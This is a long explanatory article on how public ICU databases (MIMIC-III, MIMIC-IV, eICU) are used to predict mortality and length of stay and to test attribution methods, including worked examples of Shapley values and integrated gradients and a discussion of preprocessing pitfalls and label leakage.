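# Intensive-care mortality and length-of-stay prediction as a test of explanation methods

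## The databases, the two prediction tasks and what an explanation is

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients who are ill enough to need constant monitoring, which produces a dense record of heart rate and blood pressure (hourly or more often), blood tests, drugs, fluids and nurses' notes. Researchers train machine-learning models on these records to predict, among other things, whether a patient will die before leaving hospital and how long the patient will stay in the unit. Many of the models are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can tell by inspecting one why it gave a particular patient a high risk. Other researchers have therefore developed methods that explain individual predictions. Much of the work on whether these explanations are any good uses the same few public databases and the same two predictions.

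### The databases and who may use them

MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) covers patients in the critical care units of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between 2001 and 2012. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it. The database contains 61,532 ICU stays, according to MIT's documentation page *The icustays table*. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients aged 16 or over account for 53,423 of them and newborns for the rest. The adults had a median age of 65.8 years and spent a median of 2.1 days in the ICU, and 11.5% died in hospital. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results. To protect privacy, the team moved each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200, keeping the intervals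 intact, and shifted the birth dates of patients over 89 so that they appear in the data as more than 300 years old.

MIMIC is a family of databases. The first held bedside waveforms and transcribed paper records for just over 90 patients, according to Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. MIMIC-II followed in 2010 and MIMIC-III in 2015.

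The eICU Collaborative Research Database comes from the eICU Program, a remote-monitoring service that Philips Healthcare sells to hospitals. Off-site clinicians watch ICU patients and alert the local staff, and Philips archives the data. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the part that Philips and MIT made public, which covers 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median stay was 1.57 days, and about 9% of stays ended in a death in hospital. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III does not take part in the eICU Program, so the two databases are independent, and a result that holds in both is less likely to come from one hospital's practices. The eICU data are uneven because hospitals document care differently, and only 152 of the 208 have any entries in the table of drug infusions. The public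 data also lack the free-text notes, so researchers who want to explain predictions from text generally use MIMIC.

MIMIC-IV is the current successor to MIMIC-III. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) has 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. It gives a rough three-year window for each patient's real admission date, which MIMIC-III does not, so researchers can follow changes in medical practice. Both databases come from the same hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012, so repeating a MIMIC-III result on MIMIC-IV is a weaker check than repeating it on eICU.

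All three databases are free, but applicants have to qualify for access. They are hosted on PhysioNet, a platform for medical research data with close ties to the MIT laboratory. An applicant takes a course on research with human subjects, becomes a "credentialed user" and signs a data use agreement that forbids trying to identify patients. MIT asks students and postdocs to name their supervisor as a reference. The eICU agreement also requires users to release the code behind anything they publish. People who only want to see the format can download the *eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo* without applying.

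Access has become harder recently. In July 2025 PhysioNet began blocking certain datasets for users in or affiliated with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, to comply with a US Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data. In September 2025 it reminded users that they may not share MIMIC data with third parties, including many online language-model services, and strongly recommended running language models locally. Since June 2026 it has warned of significant delays in reviewing applications, after staff changes.

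### Predicting death and length of stay

In the mortality task, a model predicts each patient's probability of dying before discharge from hospital, usually from the first 24 or 48 hours of ICU data. The true outcome is easy to establish. For example, *MIMIC-IF* (2021), an early comparison of explanation methods on MIMIC-IV, counts a patient as an in-hospital death if and only if the admissions table has a time of death. Since most patients survive, a model that predicted survival for everybody would be right almost nine times in ten. Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who lived. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

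Hospitals already use predictions of this kind. The APACHE IV score comes from a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs are measurements from the first 24 hours, chronic illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis. Hospitals can compare their actual deaths with the number predicted over many patients, and a hospital that loses fewer patients than predicted may have policies worth copying. *ISeeU2* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2020) adds a second use, finding the patients whose outcomes were unexpected. Neither use requires anyone to act on one patient's prediction at the bedside, where an explanation would matter most.

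The case for more complicated models is that they predict better. In *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset*, Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani (2020) trained a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in sequence, on the first 24 hours of eICU data. It reached an AUROC of 0.838, against 0.773 for APACHE. A logistic regression on the same inputs reached 0.799, so a good part of the gain over APACHE did not require a neural network.

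Length of stay (LoS) is the time a patient spends in the ICU. It matters to hospitals mainly because of costs and bed planning. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues call it one of the most important factors in overall hospital costs, and a unit that knows who will leave this week can plan admissions. Studies define the prediction task differently. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017), whose MIMIC-III versions of both tasks are widely reused, predicts the remaining stay every hour and sorts it into ranges. A competing MIMIC-III benchmark by Purushotham and colleagues predicts the number of days once, from the first 24 or 48 hours. *Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an irregular, sparse clinical time series dataset* (Bui, Warrier and Gupta, 2024) describes this difference and itself predicts only whether the stay will exceed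 three days. Scores and explanations cannot be compared across these versions because each predicts a different outcome.

LoS is also harder to predict. Harutyunyan and colleagues got their worst results on it out of four tasks, and their best model for predicting the length of stay directly was off by about 94 hours on average. They put this down partly to the difficulty of telling, say, a three-day stay from a four-day one. When they instead predicted whether a stay would last longer than seven days, using data from the first 24 hours, the AUROC was a respectable 0.84.

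Length-of-stay predictions are harder to explain because a short stay can mean a quick recovery or an early death. In the eICU patients whom Sheikhalishahi and colleagues selected, those who died had spent less time in hospital than the survivors (3.9 days against 5.4) but more time in the ICU (3.2 against 2.2). A physician therefore cannot immediately reject an explanation in which a very abnormal blood test shortens the predicted stay. For mortality, the expected direction of such an effect is usually clear.

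### What an attribution is

Most of the explanations in this literature are attributions. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. For a model $f$ and an input $x$ of $d$ numbers, the method returns $d$ scores, where $A_i$ represents the importance of $x_i$ to the prediction $f(x)$. In ICU data, each variable at each hour is one of these numbers, so twenty variables over 48 hours make 960 scores for one patient. Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning that they work on an already trained model.

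A made-up model with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work. The inputs are blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen, and mean arterial blood pressure. The patient has a lactate of 4 mmol/L and a pressure of 55 mmHg. The methods compare this patient with a reference case, the baseline; let it be a lactate of 1 and a pressure of 85. To keep the arithmetic short, let $a$ run from 0 at the baseline lactate to 1 at the patient's lactate, and let $b$ do the same for pressure. The model's predicted risk of death is

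$$f(a,b) = 0.05 + 0.10\,a + 0.05\,b + 0.12\,a^2 b .$$

The baseline case has a risk of 0.05 and the patient a risk of 0.32. High lactate alone would raise the risk to 0.15, and low blood pressure alone would raise it to 0.10. An interaction between the two adds another 0.12 only when both are abnormal. An attribution has to divide the total rise of 0.27 between the two inputs, and the difficulty is how to allocate the interaction's 0.12.

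Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction with the inputs in $S$ at the patient's values and the others at baseline. (Other ways of treating the absent inputs exist, and they change the result.) In words: switch the inputs from baseline to the patient's values one at a time, note how far the prediction moves when input $i$ switches, and average over every possible order. Here there are two orders. If lactate switches first, the risk goes from 0.05 to 0.15, a rise of 0.10. If it switches second, the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.32, a rise of 0.22. Lactate's Shapley value is the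 average, 0.16. Pressure contributes 0.05 when it goes first and 0.17 when it goes second, so it gets 0.11.

The two values add up to 0.27. Fan and colleagues note that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the scores account for the whole prediction, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more. Calculating them exactly requires going through every subset of the inputs. Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, and 960 have more than any computer could go through, so researchers use approximations such as Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

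Integrated gradients avoids the subsets by moving all the inputs together, in a straight line from the baseline $x^0$ to the patient $x$, and adding up how steeply the prediction responds to each input on the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$ along the line. The slope with respect to lactate is $0.10 + 0.24ab$, which becomes $0.10 + 0.24\alpha^2$ and integrates to 0.18. The slope with respect to pressure is $0.05 + 0.12a^2$, which integrates to 0.09. The two results also add up to 0.27. The method needs access to the model's gradients, so it suits neural networks and does not work on ordinary decision trees. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps; Fan and colleagues used 50.

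Occlusion is the simplest method. It resets one input, or one stretch of hours, to the baseline and records how far the prediction falls.

| Method | Lactate | Blood pressure | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Occlusion overshoots because it attributes the full interaction to each input. The other two methods count the interaction once but split it differently. Shapley values give each input half of the 0.12. Integrated gradients gives two thirds to lactate, because lactate is squared in the interaction and the method is sensitive to the shape of the curve between the two end points. All these numbers are arithmetically correct and describe the same model and patient.

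The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. The baseline lactate of 1 is a healthy person's value. With a baseline of 2, which might be closer to a typical ICU patient's value, lactate's Shapley value drops from 0.16 to 0.12 and pressure's rises to just under 0.12. The two Shapley values are now almost equal, although the model and the patient have not changed.

LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the patient's data by switching inputs on and off, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted linear regression to the predictions. The regression's coefficients are the attributions. Attention is a component of some neural networks that calculates how much weight each part of the input, such as each hour, gets in the next step of the computation. Some researchers present those weights directly as an explanation, and others first combine them with gradients.

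### Faithful, plausible, useful

A "good" explanation can mean at least three things, and studies in this area have often tested one and drawn conclusions about another.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. A faithful explanation can be medically implausible, because the model itself may rely on inputs in ways that make no medical sense. Researchers usually estimate faithfulness by removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. Fan and colleagues treat faithfulness as the minimum requirement, and accept that a faithful explanation may give no immediately useful insight.

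An explanation is plausible if it agrees with medical knowledge. It is easy to build one that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a program could give "high lactate, low blood pressure, reduced consciousness" as the explanation for every high-risk prediction, regardless of how the model reached it. Most physicians would agree with most of the program's output, but it would contain no information about the model.

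An explanation is clinically useful if it improves a clinician's judgement or decisions, or the patient's outcome. It can be faithful and plausible without being useful. For example, a physician treating a patient in shock learns nothing from being told that low blood pressure contributed most to the model's prediction.

Predictive models often use red cell distribution width, a measure of how much a patient's red blood cells vary in size, but clinicians do not understand well what it signifies, according to *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019), a study on MIMIC-III. An explanation that names it may be faithful to the model but not useful, because the reader cannot act on it. The study therefore limited its explanations to a list of permitted laboratory tests, which also reflected clinicians' preferences between closely related tests, such as hemoglobin over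 hematocrit. This makes the explanations more readable but possibly less faithful, because they cannot include a test outside the list even if the model behind an alert relies on it.

An explanation that is faithful but implausible is useful because it can show that a model has learned a spurious correlation. In *ISeeU*, one of the earlier attempts of this kind, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2019) applied Shapley values to a MIMIC-III mortality model and said they wanted to make sure that such models learn relevant features and not spurious correlations. An explanation can only expose a spurious correlation by being implausible, but the reader has to know already that it is faithful, because otherwise the strange result might come from the explanation method and the model might be fine.

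### Why researchers settled on these tasks

The first reason is that the data are available. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021), which compares explanations of mortality predictions from clinical text, attributes MIMIC-III's popularity to its being the only public source "of its type and scale". That description is fair for text but was already too strong for measurements, given eICU and two smaller European databases, AmsterdamUMCdb from the Netherlands and HiRID from Switzerland. Still, a researcher with a new explanation method and no hospital partner could get data on tens of thousands of real ICU stays after a training course and some paperwork, which is very unusual in medicine.

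Shared cohorts came next. Harutyunyan and colleagues complained that nobody could measure progress in clinical machine learning while every team used its own patients and task definition. They modelled their benchmark on ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which the winning error rate fell from 28% to 3% between 2010 and 2016. They published code that lets anyone with access to MIMIC-III rebuild the same 42,276 stays. A shared cohort also helps in comparing explanations, because if two teams get different results from integrated gradients on the same patients and task, the difference can't come from the patients. Convention later influenced the choice of task too. *MIMIC-IF* justifies its choice of in-hospital mortality partly by the number of earlier benchmarks that had used it.

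The tasks are also a demanding test of explanation methods. Their inputs change over time, so an explanation has to identify the hour as well as the variable. A lactate of 4 means something quite different when it is falling than when it is rising. Clinicians may care more about the change than the level, which is why *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* explains rises in risk. The stakes are high enough that people want reasons for predictions. Fan and colleagues point to practising clinicians who name explainability as a barrier to adoption, and to regulations that require a justification for automated decisions. Explanations can also be checked against medical knowledge, unlike explanations of advertisement-click predictions. Physicians know which way lactate, blood pressure and level of consciousness should push a risk of death, and scores such as APACHE have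 long quantified these effects.

The drawback is that nobody knows the correct explanation of a real patient's prediction. In a photograph of a dog, anyone can outline the dog, and a good explanation of the label "dog" should fall mostly inside the outline. With artificial data, the researcher decides in advance which inputs determine the outcome. A hospital record contains the patient's outcome, but not the reason a model predicted 32% for that patient.

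Even complete knowledge of the model would not fully settle which explanation is correct. The two-input example has a simple, known formula, but there are still two reasonable ways to divide credit for the interaction. The problem is worse in real records because many inputs carry nearly the same information. Hemoglobin and hematocrit, for example, rise and fall together, so a model that relies on hemoglobin and one that relies on hematocrit can make almost identical predictions. A method that splits credit evenly between the two measurements is therefore hard to call wrong.

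Physicians can say why a patient was in danger, which helps test whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it describes the model accurately. If a physician disagrees with an explanation, the method may have misdescribed the model, the model may have learned something false, or the model may have found a real regularity that medicine does not yet understand, as may be the case with red cell distribution width.

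Researchers have had to rely on indirect tests, which depend on how they prepared the data. To "remove" a lactate value from a patient's record, for example, they have to replace it with another number, and in many records a good share of the numbers already fill in for measurements that nobody took.

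## From hospital records to benchmark: how MIMIC-III and eICU data are prepared

An ICU record is a list of timestamped events, such as a heart rate at 10:20 and a blood sample at 13:30. Most prediction models need a table of fixed size, with one row per hour and one column per variable. Researchers therefore convert the list into a table before training, and their choices determine which patients and measurements an explanation can refer to.

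The patient from the earlier example, with a lactate of 4 and a blood pressure of 55, can illustrate how the data are prepared. Suppose the first blood sample, taken three and a half hours after arrival in the ICU, had a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L and a pH of 7.24, which is too acidic (normal is about 7.4). A second sample, at fifteen and a half hours, had a lactate of 2.1 and a pH of 7.36. Nurses charted the heart rate about once an hour, except in the third hour, when the patient was away for a scan. The patient left the ICU alive after 80 hours and went home after another six days on a ward.

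### Which stays the MIMIC-III benchmark keeps

Harutyunyan and colleagues drop every hospital admission with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units, because it would be unclear which stay a later death belongs to. They also drop patients under 18. These exclusions leave 42,276 stays from 33,798 patients. They set aside 15% of the patients, with all their stays, as a fixed test set, so no patient appears in both the training and test data.

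For the mortality task, they also drop stays shorter than 48 hours and stays with no observations in the first 48 hours. This removes half of the stays and leaves 21,139. In 2,797 of these (13.2%), the patient died in hospital.

A prediction at hour 48 makes no sense for a patient who has already left or died, so some rule of this kind is unavoidable, but it removes the fastest deaths. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) applies the same rule to MIMIC-IV, which excludes 34,224 of 65,366 first stays. Of the excluded patients, 1,994 died in the ICU within 48 hours, and another 926 left the ICU within 48 hours and died later in hospital. *Predicting ICU In-Hospital Mortality Using Adaptive Transformer Layer Fusion* (2025) gives a death rate of 10.84% for a MIMIC-IV cohort that also numbers 65,366. If the two cohorts are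 the same, the 48-hour rule excludes about four in ten of the deaths. An explanation of a 48-hour model therefore describes risk among people who have survived two days of intensive care, and may not apply to someone who arrives in overwhelming shock.

### Seventeen variables become 76 inputs

From the hundreds of millions of events in the remaining stays, Harutyunyan and colleagues keep 17 variables:

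- heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature and oxygen saturation
- systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure
- the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes
- glucose and pH
- height and weight
- capillary refill rate, a bedside check of circulation
- the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, as a total and as three separate scores for eyes, speech and movement

Lactate is not on the list, so the invented patient's two lactate results disappear at this point. No attribution for a model trained on these inputs can include lactate. If the model has learned to recognise shock, the explanation has to attribute its prediction to something that changes along with lactate, such as pH or blood pressure. A physician who sees pH at the top of an explanation can't tell whether pH mattered in itself or was a proxy for a missing variable.

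Even a simple variable like weight needs preparation. MIMIC-III records it under eight item numbers and in kilograms, pounds and ounces, so the benchmark code merges the records and converts the units.

Next comes binning. For their neural networks, Harutyunyan and colleagues divide the stay into one-hour intervals and keep the last value in each. They tried intervals of 0.8 hours and found no improvement. Then they fill the gaps, which is known as imputation. An empty hour gets the previous value if there is one, and otherwise a preset "normal" value, such as 86 for heart rate and 7.4 for pH. A separate input, the missingness indicator or mask, is 1 if somebody measured the variable in that hour and 0 if the value is a filler. The first five hours of the invented patient look like this:

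| Hour | Heart rate charted | Heart-rate input | Mask | pH measured | pH input | Mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 112 | 112 | 1 | none | 7.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 118, then 131 | 131 | 1 | none | 7.40 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 131 | 0 | none | 7.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 121 | 121 | 1 | 7.24 | 7.24 | 1 |
| 5 | 119 | 119 | 1 | none | 7.24 | 0 |

The pH stays at 7.24 until hour 15, changes to 7.36 in hour 16 and stays there until hour 48. Only two of the 48 pH values that the model receives are measurements.

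The code then rescales the numerical variables to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and turns each categorical variable into yes/no columns, one per category. The 17 variables become 76 inputs per hour: 12 columns for the numerical variables, 47 for the five categorical variables (four of which are Glasgow Coma Scale scores), and 17 for the masks. Over 48 hours, the model receives 3,648 numbers. Anyone who wants a single score for "consciousness" has to add up attributions from dozens of columns in each hour.

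Purushotham, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets*, fill missing values backward as well as forward, so a blood test first done in hour 4 also supplies the values for hours 1 to 3. The model predicts at hour 24 or 48, so it gets no information from after the prediction. But an attribution can assign importance to a value at hour 1 that was not measured until hour 4.

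Rocheteau, Liò and Hyland (2021), in *Temporal Pointwise Convolutional Networks for Length of Stay Prediction*, do keep lactate in their eICU data. They carry the last value forward and replace the mask with a "decay indicator" of $0.75^j$, where $j$ is the time since the last recording. With $j$ in hours, the patient's lactate of 4.0 has an indicator of 1 when it is new, 0.75 an hour later and 0.04 after eleven hours, just before the next sample. The indicator lets the model learn to discount old results. This helped a little in their tests, where removing the indicators raised the average error in predicting remaining length of stay from 1.78 to 1.84 days.

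### What an attribution can land on

An attribution method treats all of these numbers alike. In hours 1 to 3 the patient's pH input is 7.40, although the blood was quite possibly already acidic. The 7.40 may lower the model's predicted risk, and a faithful attribution will then show that a normal pH in hour 2 lowered it, which is correct about the model but misleading about the patient. The choice of baseline can also hide the problem. If integrated gradients uses a baseline pH of 7.40, the pH inputs for those three hours get an attribution of exactly zero, because they equal the baseline. If the baseline is the average pH in the data, their attributions are generally not zero.

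Carrying values forward also duplicates measurements. The single measurement of 7.24 fills twelve hours, so adding up the variable's attributions over time counts it twelve times. Deleting the value in hour 4 to test faithfulness leaves eleven copies in place.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) extracted hourly values for 181 laboratory tests and vital signs from MIMIC-III and found that more than 90% were missing. After they merged items that measure the same thing into 68 clinical concepts, 78% were still missing. Heart rate is usually recorded, but most of the laboratory values in any such table are imputed.

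An explanation method can also attribute a prediction to the mask, and so to the fact that somebody ordered a test. The benchmark's logistic regression has no masks, but its inputs still contain this information. Harutyunyan and colleagues summarise each variable with six statistics, including the number of measurements, over each of seven periods of the stay, which gives 714 inputs.

Test ordering predicts death because clinicians test the patients they are worried about. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) examined how well this carries over to other hospitals. Pike trained models on 7,762 Boston patients and added information in stages. Adding summaries of how measurements changed over 48 hours to the latest values raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870 in later Boston patients and from 0.790 to 0.819 in eICU. Adding the timing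 and frequency of the measurements raised it further in Boston, to 0.876, but not in eICU, where it slipped to 0.818. When Pike counted every eICU hospital equally, the timing information made the predictions significantly worse.

Measurement timing did help the models that Pike trained on eICU, both in eICU hospitals they had not seen and in Boston. Pike suggests that the benefit may depend on whether the training data include enough different measurement habits. An attribution to "pH measured in hour 4" can therefore be faithful and still describe one hospital's routine. Its use at the bedside is also doubtful, since the physician reading it may have ordered the test.

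### The eICU benchmark

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues designed their eICU benchmark to be consistent with the MIMIC-III one, but several steps differ. They select adults with at least 15 records, which gives 73,718 patients. For the mortality task, they also require a known outcome and a stay of at least 48 hours, which leaves 30,680. The benchmark uses 20 variables, 13 numerical and seven categorical. Most also appear in the MIMIC-III benchmark, but age, gender, ethnicity and admission diagnosis are new. Lactate is again absent.

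The paper groups records by hour, fills missing values with the mean of the hour, and keeps the hour's last valid record. It does not explain how it handles an hour without any readings, which has no mean. Its equation for the model's input contains the values but no masks to mark which ones were filled in, so an explanation of this model cannot distinguish a measured pH from a filled-in one. The paper evaluates the model by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves as the test set once.

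Their main model is a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM). An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory that can carry information across many hours. A bidirectional one runs through the sequence twice, forward and backward, and combines the results. The mortality scores, as AUROC, are:

| Model | First 24 hours | First 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.799 | 0.823 |
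| One-layer neural network | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| BiLSTM, all inputs | 0.838 | 0.866 |
| BiLSTM, numerical inputs only | 0.766 | 0.808 |
| BiLSTM, categorical inputs only | 0.786 | 0.806 |

At a threshold that catches 90% of the deaths, the model with the best score, 0.866, also flags 39% of the survivors. In the last two rows, seven categorical inputs, three of which never change during the stay, predict death about as well as all the vital signs and blood tests together. An explanation that shows only curves of heart rate and blood pressure, as many do, would therefore omit much of the information available to this model.

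On MIMIC-III, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that neural networks beat logistic regression on every task, but for mortality the advantage was statistically significant for only three of six networks. They attribute this to the small test set of 3,236 stays. Their logistic regression also consistently overestimated the risk of death, which simple recalibration can correct. Someone who mainly wants to understand the predictions might reasonably question whether to use a neural network.

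### Why length of stay is the harder target

Length of stay is hard to predict partly because most stays are short and a few are very long. In the eICU cohort of Rocheteau and colleagues, the remaining stay, taken at every hour, has a median of 1.67 days and a mean of 3.47 days. Long stays weigh heavily in such a dataset because they contribute more hours. A model that always predicts the median is off by 2.76 days on average, and a standard LSTM is off by 2.39 days, about nine hours less.

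The usual training objective, squared error, makes the skew worse. It penalises a prediction of 10 days for a 20-day stay 25 times as heavily as a prediction of 2 days for a 4-day stay. Rocheteau and colleagues replace it with the squared difference of the logarithms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\log \hat{y}_t - \log y_t\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $y_t$ is the true remaining stay at hour $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ the prediction. Both errors are now equally bad, because both are off by a factor of two. For their own network this reduced the average error from 2.21 to 1.78 days. It remained poor at recognising very long stays on the first day.

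Death is another part, because the labels do not distinguish it from discharge. If the invented patient had died at hour 80, every label for the ICU stay would be the same. Rocheteau and colleagues found that training their network to predict mortality at the same time cut its average error on eICU further, to 1.55 days. They attributed the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra task kept the network from overfitting, rather than to the network learning to tell death from discharge.

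Rocheteau and colleagues say that length of stay also depends heavily on operational factors. A patient who is well enough to leave on Friday may wait until Monday for a bed on a ward, and vital signs don't show this. They also cite a study by Mak and colleagues in which clinicians' estimates of discharge dates were off by 3.82 days on average. An attribution method will still divide the whole prediction among the recorded inputs, because it has no others.

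Finally, there are the differing definitions of length of stay. At hour 24 the invented patient has 56 hours left in the ICU and 200 in hospital, and the correct answer depends on the study:

| Study | What the model predicts | Correct answer at hour 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues, main task | Remaining ICU time, in ten ranges | Two to three days |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues, extra test | ICU stay over seven days | No |
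| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues | Remaining ICU time | 2.3 days |
| Rocheteau and colleagues | Remaining ICU time | 2.3 days |
| Nestor and colleagues | ICU stay over three days | Yes |
| Purushotham and colleagues | Whole hospital stay | 9.3 days |

Whether a patient's stay counts as long depends on the threshold, so an input that pushes the prediction toward "over three days" does not necessarily push it toward "over seven". The length of the hospital stay also depends on factors after the ICU, such as whether the patient has somewhere to go when discharged.

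### A length-of-stay score that uses the future

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.643 for predicting length of stay with a BiLSTM, which looks far better than any other result in this literature. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. Always predicting the mean scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. Their linear regression reached 0.024 and their one-layer neural network 0.048. They attribute the difference to the BiLSTM's ability to capture how a patient changes over time.

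The published equations suggest another reason. At each hour $t$ the model predicts the remaining stay as

$$\hat{y}_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W \cdot h_t), \qquad h_t = [\overrightarrow{h}_t ; \overleftarrow{h}_t],$$

where $\overrightarrow{h}_t$ summarises the records up to hour $t$ and $\overleftarrow{h}_t$ summarises the records from the end of the stay back to hour $t$. (ReLU just replaces negative values with zero.) So the prediction at hour 10 draws on records from hours 11, 12 and onward, which would not exist yet in a real ICU. The paper presents this as an advantage, since the model sees the context of the "following records" too. This is label leakage: the inputs include information from after the time of prediction.

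For remaining length of stay the leak is especially bad, because the network doesn't need to understand the later records. It only needs to count them. The task has 3,054,314 hourly records for 73,389 stays, about 42 per stay, and the paper gives the mean stay for this task as 1.86 days, or about 45 hours. The number of records still to come is therefore close to the number of hours still to come. (Elsewhere the paper puts the average ICU stay at 2.32 and at 3.9 days, so the comparison is rough.)

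The paper's own description implies that the model has access to later records. It is an inference that this access explains the high score, and none of the benchmark papers discussed here makes it, but the other results fit it well. The BiLSTM has an R-squared of 0.610 with only the numerical inputs, and the same score with only the categorical ones, such as gender, admission diagnosis and coma scores. It would be odd for two sets of inputs with no variable in common to be equally informative about discharge, unless most of the information were in the length of the sequence, which is the same for both.

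Models that only look backward in time do much worse. Rocheteau and colleagues also predicted the remaining stay every hour on eICU, and got an R-squared of 0.09 from both a standard LSTM and a transformer. Their own model, designed to prevent leakage of future data, reached 0.27, or 0.37 when it was also trained to predict mortality. These scores are lower even though their data included 87 time series, compared with 20 variables in the other benchmark.

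The comparison is not controlled. Rocheteau and colleagues used 146,671 stays, about twice as many, with different selection rules and a different training objective. The linear regression that scored 0.024 also used only data from the current hour, so some of the BiLSTM's gain could legitimately come from past data. But an LSTM with full access to the past scored 0.09, so past data alone seems unlikely to explain a score of 0.64. Removing the BiLSTM's backward pass and retraining would test this directly, and anyone with access to eICU can do it because the code is public.

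Harutyunyan and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They also use some bidirectional layers, but they switch to left-to-right layers when a network makes predictions for every hour of a stay in one pass, so that it cannot use future data. The eICU mortality scores should not have this problem, because the model predicts mortality only once, after processing 24 or 48 hours of data.

Attributions for each hour could have exposed the leak, because they would show the prediction at hour 10 depending on inputs from hour 30. Many papers add attributions up by variable, which would remove this timing information and leave only a plausible ranking of heart rate, blood pressure and coma score.

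Rocheteau and colleagues ranked the input variables by applying integrated gradients to predictions at 24 hours, with average values as the baseline, and averaging the absolute attributions over hours and patients. The highest-ranked inputs include troponin I, which signals heart damage, and several ventilator settings. Lactate is also in the top 25. They interpret the list as signs of organ failure and infection, both known causes of long stays. Comparing the list with known causes is a mild test of plausibility, because taking absolute values removes the direction of each effect. The list can't show whether a high lactate made the predicted stay longer or shorter.

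### One database, many cohorts

Two papers that both report "mortality prediction on MIMIC-III" may have studied different patients. Purushotham and colleagues include only the first admission of patients aged 16 or over, and do not require 48 hours in the ICU. Their data has about 35,600 admissions and a death rate of 10.5%, compared with 21,139 stays and a death rate of 13.2% in the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues. Nestor and colleagues require 36 hours and predict death in the ICU, which leaves out later deaths on a ward. Fan and colleagues test attribution methods on another selection, with 31 variables.

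Cohort sizes still differ when papers describe their patients more narrowly. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* uses only patients from 2008 to 2012, whose data the hospital recorded in a system called MetaVision, and has 19,714 admissions. Pike also uses MetaVision patients from the same database but has 7,762. The first study requires patients to be alive 48 hours after admission, while Pike requires them to still be in the ICU. In eICU, Pike's rules for a 48-hour mortality cohort give 54,787 patients, while Sheikhalishahi and colleagues have 30,680.

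The choice of input variables can affect results more than the choice of patients. Purushotham and colleagues ran their neural network on three sets of inputs from the first 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.866 with 17 processed variables (three of them from diagnosis codes), 0.873 with 20 raw variables, and 0.941 with 135 raw variables. An ensemble of simpler methods did not improve with the larger set, scoring 0.867 with 17 variables and 0.866 with 135. The researchers conclude that deep networks learn better from raw data.

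According to Purushotham and colleagues, Johnson and colleagues reviewed 28 publications on MIMIC mortality prediction and found so much variation between studies that they called for better reporting of the prediction task. This variation also makes explanations hard to compare. If one paper finds that blood pressure matters most and another finds that urine output does, the reason may be that only the second model had urine output among its inputs.

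### Performance over the years

The benchmarks split patients into training and test sets without regard to date, so models are trained and tested on patients from the same years. The public MIMIC-III data can't be split by year because its dates have been shifted. Nestor and colleagues obtained special access to the real years and tested models on each year after training them on patients from all earlier years.

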